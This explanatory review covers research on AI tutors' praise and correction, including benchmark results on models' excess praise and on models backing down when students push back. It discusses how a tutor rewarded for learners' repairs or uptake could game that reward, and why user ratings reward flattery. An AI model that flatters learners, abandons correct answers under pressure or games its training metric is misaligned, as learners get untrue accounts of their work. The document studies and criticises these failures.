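Vennemeyer and colleagues applied the measure to four models, using invented users and questions from existing tests:

| Model | Replies with any praise | Replies with excess praise |
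|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 68% | 15% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 74% | 12% |
| Qwen3 30B | 82% | 29% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 88% | 32% |

The rate of excessive praise depended more on the subject than on the model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 praised too much in 0.3% of replies about chemistry and 1.3% of those about economics, but in 42% of replies to users' moral reasoning. For moral reasoning, the rate was 54% for GPT-5.4 and 68% for DeepSeek V4 Flash. A model can call almost any argument thoughtful, whereas a multiple-choice answer in chemistry is right or wrong. Most of the excess praise described ordinary contributions as insightful or sophisticated. These results suggest that a tutor for essays needs closer checking than one that marks multiple-choice chemistry. The tests did not include conversation practice in a foreign language, where a tutor can praise both what learners say and how they say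 it.

Adding "What do you think?" to the same messages raised the share of replies with excess praise from 20% to 38% for Qwen3 30B and from 10% to 14% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Learners who show a tutor their work usually want its opinion, even when they don't ask for it.

The automatic rates are approximate. When the researchers labelled replies by hand, they found excess praise in 17% of those from GPT-5.4 and 19% of those from Claude Sonnet 4.6. This reverses the order in the table, but the difference is well within the margin of error. In school mathematics, the hand-labelled rates were 3% for GPT-5.4 and 17% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, so a tutor can still overpraise in a subject with clear right answers.

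People also disagree about what counts as excessive. The two researchers who labelled the replies reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.74, on a scale where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means complete agreement. Two American schoolteachers, each with more than 30 years of experience, received only a definition of praise and reached 0.58 with each other. Their average agreement with the researchers was 0.45. Given one excessive and one acceptable reply, the measure scores the excessive one higher about 92% of the time by the researchers' labels and 84% by the teachers'. Adding up the praise gives 76% by the teachers' labels. The measure therefore captures something that experienced teachers recognise, but a developer who adopted it would also adopt a small research team's judgement of what is excessive.

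The measure doesn't count too little praise, so a tutor that never praised anyone would get a perfect score. GPT-5.4's replies contained 0.43 of praise on average where the formula allowed least (0.04) and 1.87 where it allowed most (8.12, adding the three kinds together). The people who labelled the replies judged only whether praise was excessive, so a large allowance means that almost no amount of praise would have seemed excessive. It doesn't measure how much praise the user needed, so the gap between 1.87 and 8.12 doesn't show that the best work received too little.

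### Backing down when the learner objects

Kasneci and Kasneci tested whether an AI tutor stands by a correction. Their benchmark, EduFrameTrap, covers 360 misconceptions in mathematics, physics, economics, chemistry, biology and computer science. In each conversation, a scripted student states a misconception, the tutor replies, the student pushes back, and the tutor gives a second reply, which is the only one scored.

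The student pushes back by appealing to authority, by appealing to feelings, or by using advanced language that doesn't fit the lesson, such as bringing in relativity to defend a mistake about introductory mechanics. Kasneci and Kasneci also varied how confident the student sounded. They kept 252 of the misconceptions for the final test, which gave about 2,270 conversations for each model.

| How the student pushes back | GPT-5.2 backs down | Claude Sonnet 4.5 backs down |
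|---|---|---|
| Advanced jargon | 7.7% | 17.9% |
| Authority ("my notes say I'm right") | 16.8% | 15.3% |
| Feelings ("please don't tell me I'm wrong") | 18.1% | 8.9% |
| All three | 14.2% | 14.0% |

The models backed down at nearly the same overall rate but in different situations, so the overall rate alone would not show a developer what to fix. GPT-5.2 backed down most often when correcting the student seemed unkind, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 when the student sounded knowledgeable. The differences were larger within individual subjects. Claude Sonnet 4.5 backed down in 30% of the chemistry conversations with jargon, and GPT-5.2 in 29% of the economics conversations with an emotional appeal.

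Sounding confident did little to help the student get the models to back down. GPT-5.2 backed down at about the same rate however confident the student sounded. Claude Sonnet 4.5 backed down in response to jargon most often when the student had sounded unsure (27%, compared with 12% to 14% otherwise).

All of these rates depend heavily on who judged the replies. Kasneci and Kasneci used GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 as both tutors and judges, and decided the cases themselves when the two judges disagreed. GPT-5.2 marked none of its own replies as failures, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 marked 14.1% of them, so the judges never agreed that GPT-5.2 had backed down. Its 14.2% rate therefore comes entirely from the authors' decisions, nearly all of them on replies that the judges had disagreed about. Across both tutors, the authors settled 530 disagreements and judged the reply a failure in 520 of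 them.

The evidence for Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate is somewhat stronger. The GPT-5.2 judge flagged 5.3% of Claude's replies and the Claude judge flagged 13.9%, and the published figures imply that both judges flagged about a third of the failures in the final count. GPT-5.2 was therefore lenient when judging Claude as well as itself.

The disagreement is about when a correction is too tactful. Suppose a student insists that the class notes are right, and the tutor answers, "Your notes may be using a simplified version, and your instinct makes sense. In most cases, though, we'd say the force is zero." One reader will see a kind correction, and another will think the tutor has made the student's error sound like a matter of opinion. Anyone who sees most such replies as kind corrections will put GPT-5.2's failure rate close to zero.

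The true rate could also be higher than 14%. The authors reviewed 98 replies that both judges had passed and reclassified ten as failures. If the same share of all passed replies were failures, the overall rate would be about 23%. But the authors had also designed the benchmark and were arguing that the problem is serious, so labels from teachers with no stake in the result would be more convincing.

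Other tests of tutors have the same difficulty. In *MisconceptDialogue* (2026), five small open-weight models had to detect, diagnose and repair a student's misconception in more than 5,000 simulated mathematics dialogues. The results depended more on the criterion for success than on anything the researchers varied in the tutors.

Multiple-choice questions can be scored without a judge. In *Check My Work?*, Arvin (2025) gave five OpenAI models 14,042 exam questions from 57 subjects, either alone or after a student had suggested an answer without pressing for it ("Is it…?"). Accuracy fell by up to 15 percentage points when the suggestion was wrong and rose by almost as much when it was right. GPT-4.1-nano, the smallest model, had both the largest drop and the largest gain.

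| Model | Switched to an answer the student had mentioned |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 10.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 6.2% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 10.3% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 18.8% |

Larger models were harder to sway, but GPT-4.1 switched more often than the older GPT-4o, so developers can't assume that each new model will resist suggestion better than the last. These models are now well out of date and had to answer with a single letter, so the percentages are a poor guide to a current tutor that can work through a problem first. The more important finding is that students who already knew the answer got better help, while students with a misconception got worse help.

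*Educational Sycophancy in Multi-Turn Student Interactions with Large Language Models* (2026), a Princeton undergraduate thesis, tested eleven models on simulated conversations about school mathematics. It found the same effect of students' first suggestions. After a model had given the right answer, an appeal to authority was especially likely to make it switch to the student's wrong one, while pushback that included reasoning did the least harm. Perhaps this is because a model can check a flawed argument but not "my teacher said so". That would fit GPT-5.2's results in EduFrameTrap, but not those of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which backed down more in response to jargon than to authority, even though jargon at least resembles an argument.

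Real users can mislead a model without objecting to anything it says. In an experiment reported in *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy* (Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene, 2026), 60 adults with little experience of chatbots ranked items by their usefulness in imaginary survival situations, discussed the ranking with GPT-4o, and then revised it. People who began with worse rankings received worse advice. The more of their mistakes the model repeated in its advice, the worse their final rankings were.

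Koyuturk and colleagues point out that this can happen without any pull towards pleasing the user, because a language model is more likely to reuse whatever is already prominent in the conversation, including the user's errors. Teaching people to ask better questions helped only a little. About half of the participants learned to leave out their own assumptions and ask for criticism. Afterwards, the model was less likely to put their wrong items in the same positions, but it repeated just as many of them. The task was not tutoring, and an expert ranking is less certain than an answer in arithmetic. Still, if adults who have just had a lesson on flattery can't prevent the problem, developers shouldn't rely on a twelve-year-old to prevent it.

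### Correcting answers that were right

A tutor could avoid most of these failures by doubting every answer and never giving way, but it would then correct students who were right. A tutor can also make a false correction by agreeing with a student's self-doubt. In the Princeton thesis, models evaluating students' reasoning did worst when a student expressed doubt about sound reasoning. In those cases, they tended to diagnose a misconception that didn't exist. For the same reason, learners who apologise for correct sentences might receive unnecessary corrections, which would confirm their low opinion of their own work.

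*Catching The Correct Answer Trap* (Imran and Bulathwela, 2026) measured the trade-off between missed errors and false alarms, using explanations that real students had written on Eedi, a mathematics platform. Some students reach the right answer with a wrong method. For (−8) − (−5), a student might subtract 5 from 8 and then make the result negative because the question has several minus signs. This gives the correct answer, −3, but the same rule also gives −3 for (−5) − (−8), where the correct answer is 3. A tutor that checks only the answer will praise the student and leave the faulty rule uncorrected.

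| Model | Flawed reasoning it caught behind right answers | Sound reasoning it wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| T5-small, trained for this task | 57% | 5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 84% | 6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 82% | 32% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 84% | 45% |

The first column comes from only 61 cases, so small differences in it mean little. The smallest Llama model caught as many flawed explanations as Gemini 3 Flash did, but it also wrongly flagged errors for nearly half of the students who had reasoned well. A test that counted only caught errors would rate the two equally.

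Imran and Bulathwela estimate that, in practice, even Gemini 3 Flash would raise about 4.3 false alarms for every real misconception it found. Only 1.6% of the responses combined a right answer with flawed reasoning, so a low false-alarm rate on the rest still produces many false alarms. Letting the model think for longer did not help, and slightly lowered its overall accuracy.

Two questions produced 71% of the cases in which students got the right answer for the wrong reason. Changing the numbers in those questions would have exposed most of the faulty rules without any AI. Imran and Bulathwela also suggest asking follow-up questions instead of declaring the reasoning right or wrong. A tutor that suspects a faulty rule could say, "Try (−5) − (−8) the same way." A student using the faulty rule would get a wrong answer, and a student who reasoned well would lose only a few seconds.

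Models can also make false corrections when they are given the right answer. The statistics platform in Munich gave GPT-4 the teacher's solutions, but Herklotz and colleagues found errors in 7% of its 2,389 comments. The rate was about 11% for comments on wrong answers and just under 3% for comments on right ones. In ten cases, students had correctly written that holiday spending rises by 0.3021 euros for each extra euro of income, but GPT-4 marked this as incorrect and gave the answer as 30 cents.

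Most students will recognise that mistake as the machine's, though an unsure student may not. Herklotz and colleagues worry more about fluent explanations that are wrong, such as comments that treated a yes-or-no variable for having children as the number of children. Beginners cannot easily detect these errors. A more recent model would probably make fewer of them. But a tutor trained to defend its corrections would also defend the wrong ones, unless it learned to reconsider when a student gives a good reason.

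### Reformulating or eliciting

There is less evidence on how AI tutors word their corrections than on how teachers do, but the available evidence suggests that the form of a correction depends a good deal on how the tutor is set up.

Without instructions, a chatbot may give the learner only a corrected copy. Šekrst and Kovačić pasted 20 learner sentences into ChatGPT, which was then running GPT-5.2, and gave it no instructions. It returned corrected versions without saying what had been wrong or why. Šekrst and Kovačić compare these replies to recasts.

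The comparison with recasts is useful but loose. In conversation, a learner can mistake a recast for ordinary interest in what they said. Someone who pastes in a sentence and gets it back with changes can usually guess that the changes are corrections. But the learner still has to compare the two versions to find them, and then has nothing left to work out. If the model has also polished the style, the learner can't tell from the two versions which changes were necessary. The result comes from a few sentences and one product, so it describes a possible default that may not hold for language models in general.

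A short instruction changed what the models flagged. Five of the 20 sentences were grammatical but used everyday phrases where a scientist would use a technical term, such as "heart and blood vessel diseases" for "cardiovascular diseases". When instructed only to find errors, GPT-4o flagged 2 of 19 such phrases, while Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro flagged 15. In a follow-up that counted 18 terms, GPT-4o went from 4 to 17 once the instruction named the course, the topic and the expected style. GPT-4o could evidently identify the terms, but the general instruction did not specify that they mattered. A student would have had no sign that anything was missing.

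*Dialogue Act Patterns in GenAI-Mediated L2 Oral Practice* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is the closest equivalent to the Montreal recordings. It covers 70 practice sessions in which 12 Chinese pupils aged 14 and 15 spoke English with a voice chatbot. The chatbot had instructions to keep the conversation going and to give feedback on errors. Two English teachers coded every turn.

| Type of correction | Chatbot, 313 corrections | Montreal teachers, 686 corrections |
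|---|---|---|
| Recast | 21% | 55% |
| Explicit correction | 25% | 7% |
| Self-correction prompt | 54% | 38% |

This chatbot elicited more than the Montreal teachers did and recast much less, so AI tutors don't necessarily reformulate where a teacher would elicit. The comparison is rough because the two teams used different categories. For example, He and colleagues counted requests for clarification separately, while Lyster and Ranta counted them as corrections when they followed an error. The two coders also had trouble telling types of correction apart and agreed only moderately on explicit correction.

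The chatbot did not correct pupils very often. If the pupils took about half of the turns, it corrected roughly one in eight of theirs, while the Montreal teachers corrected about one in five. It expressed agreement or empathy 1,323 times, more than four times as often as it corrected. Much of this was probably a normal response to what the pupils were saying, like the Montreal teachers' "Oui, c'est ça", and could also mislead pupils about their grammar. He and colleagues did not count the pupils' errors, so we cannot tell from their figures how many the chatbot left uncorrected.

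The researchers compared the six pupils whose speaking improved most with the other six. A sequence in which the chatbot asked a question, the pupil answered, and the chatbot prompted the pupil to self-correct occurred in 28 of the first group's 35 sessions and in 15 of the second group's 35. The groups did not differ significantly in the total number of self-correction prompts, recasts or explicit corrections. With only 12 pupils, the difference in how often the sequence occurred is worth investigating, but it is not evidence that the prompts caused the progress. Pupils who speak more readily may give a chatbot more answers it can work with.

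Outside language learning, Herklotz and colleagues coded 276 of the Munich comments by hand and found that 97% explained why an answer was right or wrong. Only 21% suggested how students could check or manage their own work, and those suggestions took up 4% of the text. Explanations make sense after an exam, when the student has finished the problem, but a tutor that gave them halfway through would be finishing the problem for the student.

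## Which findings can set targets for an AI tutor?

Developers can change most of the behaviour described so far by instructing or training a tutor differently. They first need a training target, a stated, measurable behaviour they want the model to show. Most of the research is about human teachers, so developers usually choose a target by reasoning that because a certain kind of correction worked for teachers, a model should learn to give it.

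This reasoning can fail even when the original finding is sound. In the New Zealand experiment by Ellis, Loewen and Erlam, adults who heard "you need past tense" later did better than those who heard recasts. Loewen and Erlam also tried both kinds of correction on the same past tense ending in typed group chats. Sauro (2009) reports in *Computer-Mediated Corrective Feedback and the Development of L2 Grammar* that neither kind worked significantly better than the other or than no correction. The learners in the chats may have known the ending too poorly to benefit, so typing isn't necessarily the cause. But developers who had read only about the first experiment would have expected too much of a text tutor.

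### How an AI tutor differs from a teacher

There are good reasons to expect typed correction to work better than spoken correction. As Sauro points out, an ending such as "-ed" is easy to miss in speech but visible on a screen. Learners in a chat also have more time to read and can scroll back to compare their sentence with the corrected one.

*The effects of face-to-face and computer-mediated recasts on L2 development* (Kourtali, 2022) found the opposite. Sixty children in Greece, aged about 11, did the same tasks with a researcher either face to face or in a typed chat. Whenever they left out the "-s" in sentences like "He dance tango", the researcher replied with a short recast such as "He dances?" The median child repaired 52% of these errors in the face-to-face group and none in the chat group. The face-to-face group also improved more on a speaking test and a writing test, although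 the chat group had received more recasts (a median of 28 against 16.5).

Most of the children in the chat did not scroll back. One typed "reading book", saw the reply "She reads?" and answered "book". Kourtali suggests that the children took the typed questions as requests for information because their teachers had only corrected their conversation face to face. Learners who are used to chatbots might react differently. Kourtali also describes two other experiments. In Yilmaz's, typed recasts worked better than spoken ones. In Baralt's, typed recasts worked better in simple tasks, and spoken recasts worked better in tasks that needed more reasoning.

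The medium therefore has no consistent effect, but typed recasts seem least reliable for small grammatical endings that don't change the meaning, so a text tutor has reason to make clear that it is correcting something. Formatting alone may not be enough. In a study by Sachs and Suh that Sauro summarises, learners who saw the key words of a recast in bold and underlined were more aware of the form but no more accurate.

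"Correct as often as a good teacher" is a usable target only if developers say whether they mean per hour, per learner or per error. *SLA-LENS* calculates that teachers in two classroom studies, including the Montreal one, gave about 39 corrections an hour, which led to 20 cases of uptake and nine repairs. In a class of 25, that is fewer than two corrections per learner each hour. An AI tutor that kept to the same hourly rate in private practice would give all 39 to one learner.

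Frequent correction is probably easier to bear in private, because nobody else hears the mistake. But in the Montreal classrooms, classmates sometimes supplied the answer after the teacher elicited it. With only one learner present, the same question should lead to fewer repairs.

Findings about grammar are hardest to apply to mathematics or science. "Went" is a complete correction of "go", but telling a pupil that seven eights are 56 doesn't correct whatever led to 54. *Lernen in technologiegestützten Lernumgebungen* (2026), a short German review for teachers from Clearing House Unterricht, reports averages from a meta-analysis by Cai and colleagues of feedback in digital learning environments. The average effect on achievement was 0.23 when the feedback only marked answers right or wrong, 0.36 when it gave the correct answer, and 0.69 when it explained. Each average comes from between 7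 and 14 studies, which may differ in more than the type of feedback. Still, the results support explaining mistakes about concepts, whereas explaining every verb error in a pupil's story about a museum would soon stop the conversation.

The number of people affected also matters. A teacher's habit reaches a few classes a year, and the teacher can drop it for a pupil who reacts badly. Suppose a rule helps on average but sets back 2% of learners. Most classes of 25 will contain one such pupil or none, but a tutor with ten million users will set back 200,000. Frequent correction could plausibly be such a rule, since it helped anxious pupils least in DeKeyser's study.

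Developers who copy what a teacher did may also lose the judgement behind it. The teacher Panova and Lyster studied rarely elicited answers, so her high success rate when she did may be due as much to her choice of moments as to elicitation itself. This is a reason to prefer targets that state when to elicit over simple ones such as "elicit more". A program has one advantage over a busy teacher in choosing those moments, because it can keep a record of what each learner got right last week.

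### Experiments with chatbots

Direct evidence would avoid these problems, but there is little direct evidence about learning. *When technological momentum overshadows pedagogical alignment* reviews 103 studies of AI feedback in higher education and finds that most evaluations covered short periods and relied on people's opinions of the feedback. Pooled results can also mislead. *Effect of Artificial Intelligence on Learning* re-analyses 1,840 effect sizes from 67 meta-analyses and finds severe publication bias and extreme differences between studies.

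*Personalized language learning with an LLM chatbot* (Kamelabad, Turano and colleagues, 2026) reports one of the few experiments on when a chatbot should correct learners. Over four weeks, 66 university students, nearly all native Czech speakers, had 12 typed conversations in English with a program built on GPT-3. One group saw a correction right after a faulty message, and the other saw a list of corrections at the end of each conversation. If a message had several errors, the program corrected only the first. It randomly showed the corrected sentence, marked the wrong word in red, or did both.

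After the last conversation, the students looked at 25 of their own sentences, about 15 of which contained errors, and tried to correct them. Among the 54 students who finished the experiment, scores did not differ significantly between the two kinds of correction (*d* = 0.37). With groups of 24 and 30, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.2 to 0.9, so the result is compatible with anything from a slight advantage for one group to a large advantage for the other.

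The experiment can't show that the corrections taught the students anything, because every student received them. Kamelabad and colleagues counted errors in each conversation and found no significant change over the weeks, yet 72% of the students believed that they had learned some English. Students who saw immediate corrections had a better opinion of chatbots for language learning afterward, while the others' opinion did not change significantly. Developers could reasonably choose immediate correction because users prefer it, but they can't yet claim that it teaches more.

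Correction still seems to work when it is delayed. *The effects of feedback type and explicit associative memory* (Yilmaz, Granena and colleagues, 2024) compared two kinds of delayed correction with no correction in online communication. Both kinds led to more learning than no correction, with no significant difference between them. Clearing House Unterricht reports average effects of 0.56 for delayed feedback and 0.41 for immediate feedback, but only seven studies used a delay. An AI tutor could therefore reasonably let learners finish a story before correcting their verbs.

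A teacher may get better results than a chatbot with the same technique. Soyoof, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *From teachers to chatbots*, randomly assigned 40 Iranian learners of English to a teacher or to ChatGPT for four sessions on "a" and "the". Teachers and ChatGPT were both supposed to begin with hints and become more direct if the learner couldn't find the answer. The learners with a teacher did significantly better on both the immediate and delayed tests. In interviews, learners said they trusted the teacher more and valued the personal support. Trust may explain the result, but so may the quality of the hints. The teachers gave emotional and technical support suited to each learner, so the groups differed in the help they received as well as in who gave it.

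Other comparisons find no clear advantage for either side. Kaliisa, Misiejuk and colleagues (2025), in *How does artificial intelligence compare to human feedback?*, pooled 41 studies with 4,813 students and found an average difference in performance of 0.25, with a confidence interval from −0.11 to 0.60. In the studies of language and writing, they attribute about 95% of the variation in results to real differences between studies rather than chance. Their review counts both grammar checkers and large language models as AI, so the average is weak evidence about any one tutor.

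Some AI tools improve students' work while they are in use but have little effect afterwards. *Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great* (2026) describes a randomised trial of 257 beginners in programming. One group received AI feedback on their errors only in the first half of each module, and the other received no AI feedback. Almost all the benefits disappeared when the feedback stopped. Šekrst and Kovačić cite a similar OECD finding that students who used general-purpose AI tools produced better answers but did worse in later exams. These tools often do part of the work for the student, so the finding may not apply to a tutor that only corrects. But it does mean that developers shouldn't judge a tutor by what learners write while it is helping them.

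Learners' opinions can be equally misleading. *Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great* also describes a trial of AI feedback on writing. Students rated the feedback as far more useful than general advice on revising (*d* = 1.19), but their revisions were only slightly better (*d* = 0.19).

Opinions do matter for whether people keep practising. *AI Twin* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that restates learners' speech in better English, using a copy of their own voice, before an AI conversation partner replies. Twenty adults tried this and two alternatives, one that corrected them explicitly and one that rephrased their speech in another voice. They were more emotionally engaged by rephrasing than by explicit correction, and most engaged when the rephrasing was in their own voice. The study did not measure learning. Learners often miss recasts like these, so the most engaging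 version could also have taught them the least about their errors.

### Does it matter who learners think is correcting them?

People tend to think less of feedback when they believe a machine wrote it. *AI, Expert or Peer?* (Jacobsen, Mertens and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which researchers randomly labelled AI feedback as coming from AI or from a teacher. Teachers who read the messages found those with the AI label less credible, useful and fair, and 73% preferred the message with the teacher label.

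Jacobsen and colleagues tested whether such beliefs also affect what people do. They gave 273 German student teachers a badly written learning goal for a mathematics lesson and one of 30 messages about its flaws. Experts, fellow students and ChatGPT had each written ten of the messages. The participants guessed who had written theirs, rated it, and rewrote the goal. Only 36% of those with a ChatGPT message identified its source, barely better than guessing among three options. Participants who thought their message came from AI rated its usefulness 5.9 out of 10 on average, compared with 7.9 among those who thought it came from an expert and 7.0 among those who thought it came from a fellow student.

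Their guesses had no clear effect on how much of the feedback they used. They followed 52% of the suggestions from ChatGPT, 45% of those from experts and 42% of those from fellow students. Only the quality of the message, as judged by the researchers, significantly predicted how much they used.

The experiment was a weak test of whether distrust makes people ignore feedback. Participants were told to follow the suggestions and not use their own ideas, and the message stayed on the screen while they worked. A learner at home who distrusts a tutor can ignore its feedback. Participants also formed their own beliefs about the source, so those who disliked a message may have been more likely to think a machine wrote it.

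Studies of language learners don't show a strong effect on the use of feedback either. Yu and Xie (2025), in *Generative AI vs. teachers*, found that students acted on teachers' comments about their English writing slightly more often than on ChatGPT's. In a study by Kao and Reynolds that Jacobsen and colleagues cite, students who thought an automated system had written their feedback did better on writing tasks than those who thought a teacher had.

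It therefore seems safer to apply findings about information to AI tutors than findings about reassurance. A learner can check "'Go' should be 'went'" against a grammar book, no matter who gives the correction. But "I know you can reach this standard", which helped in the wise feedback experiments, only works if the learner believes that the speaker knows them and means it. An AI tutor can support such a claim to some extent by citing what the learner has done, but researchers have not yet shown that this has the same effect as a teacher's note.

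### What happens if developers reward repair?

Uptake and repair are tempting targets because a program can count them within seconds. Suppose a tutor earns one point whenever a learner repairs an error, and learners respond as the pupils in Montreal did. Over 100 errors, the tutor would earn 18 points if it always used recasts and 46 if it always used elicitation. If it had to choose one of the six types of correction, training would push it to elicit every time.

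The tutor would not keep earning the 46 points if it elicited every time, because the Montreal teachers could save elicitation for errors they thought pupils could fix. Let *p* be the chance that a learner can find the right answer, and suppose that a recast still earns 0.18 points on average. Eliciting would then earn the tutor more than recasting whenever *p* is above 0.18, so it would ask for an answer even from a learner with a one-in-five chance of finding it.

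To decide what helps the learner, developers would need to know three other quantities. Let *a* be the lasting benefit of finding the answer, *b* the benefit of trying and failing, and *c* the benefit of hearing the answer at once. If *a* is larger than *b*, elicitation is better when

*p* > (*c* − *b*) / (*a* − *b*).

If *a* = 3, *b* = 0 and *c* = 1, the tutor should elicit when the learner has more than a one in three chance of success. If the tutor always gives the answer after a failed attempt, *b* may be almost as large as *c*, and the learner loses little by trying first except time and patience. The values 3, 0 and 1 are invented, and the classroom experiments don't provide real ones. A repair rate can't replace them because it doesn't measure what learners remember later.

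A tutor with more freedom could find an even easier way to earn points. In Philp's experiment, learners who heard a signal to repeat a recast did so accurately more than 70% of the time. Repeating the teacher's words counts as repair, so the tutor could earn more by saying "It's 'went'. Now you say it" than by using elicitation, even though the learner would have less to do. If developers instead rewarded the tutor when learners made fewer errors, it could steer them towards simple sentences. Šekrst and Kovačić cite Schachter's 1974 finding that learners may avoid structures they find difficult, so a lack of errors doesn't prove that they have mastered them.

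Rewarding uptake would be worse. In Montreal, pupils reacted to every elicitation and to 88% of clarification requests, but to only 50% of explicit corrections. A tutor with this reward would learn to prefer a vague "Sorry?" to "Not 'go', 'went'". Lyster and Saito's averages don't support that preference. Compared with control groups, self-correction prompts had an effect on learning of 0.83 and explicit correction 0.84, though these figures are uncertain.

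Developers can still use both counts as warning signs. If learners almost never react to a tutor's recasts, they may not be noticing the corrections, or the tutor may be asking its next question too soon.

### Why there is no correct ratio of praise to correction

None of the experiments described so far tested a rule such as "three compliments for every correction", though such a rule is easy to measure. The studies of praise compared different wordings, or praise with no praise, and the studies of correction compared different ways of dealing with errors.

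A fixed ratio would also give the most praise to the learners who made the most mistakes. Under the three-to-one rule, if the tutor corrects every error, a learner who makes one error in ten sentences receives three compliments, while one who makes eight receives 24, or more than two per sentence. To keep to the ratio, the tutor would have to praise ordinary sentences or leave errors uncorrected. Many struggling learners probably also have low self-esteem, and in Brummelman's experiment inflated praise led children with low self-esteem to choose easier pictures.

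Teachers don't keep to one ratio either. In Zhao and colleagues' comparison, teachers praised the weakest answers only about a third as often as answers in general. A tutor trained to match their average rate of praise would praise weak answers far more often than the teachers did.

Even counting praise is difficult. When *SLA-LENS* used GPT-4.1 to label a Spanish lesson, the model counted "muy bien" ("very good") as praise, though the teacher was only introducing the first question of the day. A ratio also gives equal weight to "You're a genius" and "You remembered the irregular verb this time", although research on praise gives good reason to prefer the second.

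Finally, the amount of praise that people like may differ from the amount that helps them. In Jacobsen and colleagues' experiment, participants rated messages with a more positive tone as fairer and more useful, but tone was not linked to how many suggestions they followed. The messages' instructional quality was linked to both the ratings and the number of suggestions followed. These are correlations from one writing task, but they suggest that developers should decide separately what to praise and what to correct.

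### Which targets are reasonable?

The rule "never confirm an error" is mainly a value judgement about honesty. None of the studies described so far compared learners whose tutor called wrong sentences right with learners whose tutor did not. The nearest evidence is Koyuturk and colleagues' finding that people produced worse rankings when GPT-4o repeated more of their mistakes. If a trial found that beginners who heard "Perfect!" after every sentence practised for longer and eventually learned more, that would be a good reason to correct beginners less often. But developers could still refuse to let a tutor call wrong sentences right, because learners are entitled to a true answer about their own work.

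The same applies to praising only what deserves it. In Brummelman's experiment, children with high self-esteem chose harder pictures after inflated praise. If we went by that result alone, a tutor should inflate its praise for these children. Most people who object would do so because the praise is untrue, not because it fails to motivate.

Honesty does not require a tutor to correct everything. A user of the chatbot in *Using Adaptive Empathetic Responses for Teaching English* (2024) thought it shouldn't correct trivial errors such as mixing "is" and "was" when discussing the plot of a film. Another complained that it treated filler words and self-corrections as grammatical errors. These are individual comments, but they fit a wider criticism. Center for Assessment's *Evaluating Generative AI Feedback in Classroom Assessment* reports that ChatGPT's feedback often fails to show students what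 matters most and overwhelms them with comments. The program that Kamelabad and colleagues built avoided overwhelming students by correcting only the first error in each message, but that may mean correcting a missing article and ignoring a wrong verb that makes the sentence impossible to understand.

It makes more sense for a tutor to choose which errors to correct based on the aim of the task. In a conversation about museums, it might correct only what makes the learner hard to understand and save one or two recurring errors for the end. But if the learner asks "Was that all correct?", the tutor should mention the errors it did not correct.

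The right form of correction depends on what the learner already knows. According to Sauro, Panova and Lyster argue that recasts may help learners take in new forms, while correcting their own errors may strengthen their control of forms they already know. If a learner who used "went" correctly yesterday gets it wrong today, a tutor can ask for another try and give the answer if that fails.

All of these targets require the tutor to be right about the error. Šekrst and Kovačić argue that a confident but false explanation leaves a learner worse off than no explanation, because nothing about it looks wrong. A tutor should therefore say when it is unsure.

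| Candidate target | Main evidence | Strength | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never confirm an error | Koyuturk and colleagues found worse results when a chatbot repeated people's mistakes | Weak as a finding about learning; mainly a value judgement about honesty | The study was not about tutoring, and the tutor must recognise errors reliably |
| Praise specifically, and only when earned | Specific praise kept pupils on task, while inflated praise led children with low self-esteem to avoid challenges | Moderate for "specifically"; "only when earned" is partly a value judgement about honesty | Most studies involved children and measured motivation, not learning |
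| Try a self-correction prompt when the learner probably knows the answer; otherwise supply it | Lyster and Saito found that prompts, recasts and explicit correction all helped | Moderate that each form helps; weak for the rule about when to use which | Most evidence comes from human teachers, and the tutor has to estimate what the learner knows |
| Choose which errors to correct by the task's aim | Correction helped in experiments that concentrated on one or two forms | Moderate for concentrating on a few forms; weak for any particular way of choosing them | Few studies compare this with correcting everything, and learners may avoid difficult forms |
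| Make typed corrections easy to recognise | Kourtali found that children rarely repaired errors after typed recasts | Weak to moderate | Other studies favoured typed recasts, and bold type did not make learners more accurate |
| Explain mistakes about concepts | Clearing House Unterricht reports the largest average effect for explanations | Moderate | The averages compare different studies, and gains may fade when the help stops |

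## How can a model be trained towards those targets?

A tutor that meets these targets will sometimes disappoint its users by pointing out mistakes they hadn't noticed and leaving out compliments they had hoped for. Developers therefore have to decide first where the reward for its replies will come from.

### Why users' ratings are a poor reward

Users are the cheapest source of feedback, since some of them will click a thumbs-up or thumbs-down without being paid. But they tend to prefer agreement even when it misleads them. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 American adults. In two, participants imagined being someone whom an online community had judged to be in the wrong in a dispute, then read a reply that either took their side or didn't. In the third, 800 participants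 discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot that was either agreeable or disagreeing.

| Participants' rating | Change when the reply took their side |
|---|---|
| Quality of the reply | 9–15% higher |
| Trust in the AI | 6–9% higher |
| Likelihood of using it again | 13% higher |
| Belief that they were in the right | 25–62% higher |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | 10–28% lower |

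Participants often described the agreeable models as "objective" or "fair". People who mistake flattery for objectivity can't penalize it in their ratings. The differences in quality ratings are modest, but preference tuning can magnify them.

In one experiment, Cheng and colleagues compared replies in a warm, human-like tone with replies in a neutral one, and the tone did not significantly affect how far participants' judgements shifted. Developers therefore can't make a flattering tutor safe by giving it a drier style. The researchers also chose not to test replies that took no side, because people often read such replies as approval. A learner might likewise think an answer is right if the tutor doesn't mention the error in it.

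Those participants were adults discussing quarrels, which have no answer key, whereas a student who trusts a flattering tutor may later fail an exam and revise their opinion. People may also recognise unhelpful agreement if asked the right question. In *Feeling Right vs. Being Right* (Ryu, Kim and colleagues, 2026), 31 adults discussed moral dilemmas with GPT-4o. Their confidence in their choices rose by 9.0 points out of 100 when the model praised them, 8.4 when it avoided judging them, and 4.7 when it presented both sides. In interviews, they said the agreeable conversations felt supportive but unproductive. Asking learners "Did this help you find a mistake?" might therefore produce better ratings than "Did you like this reply?", though a study of 31 people discussing moral dilemmas is weak evidence for that.

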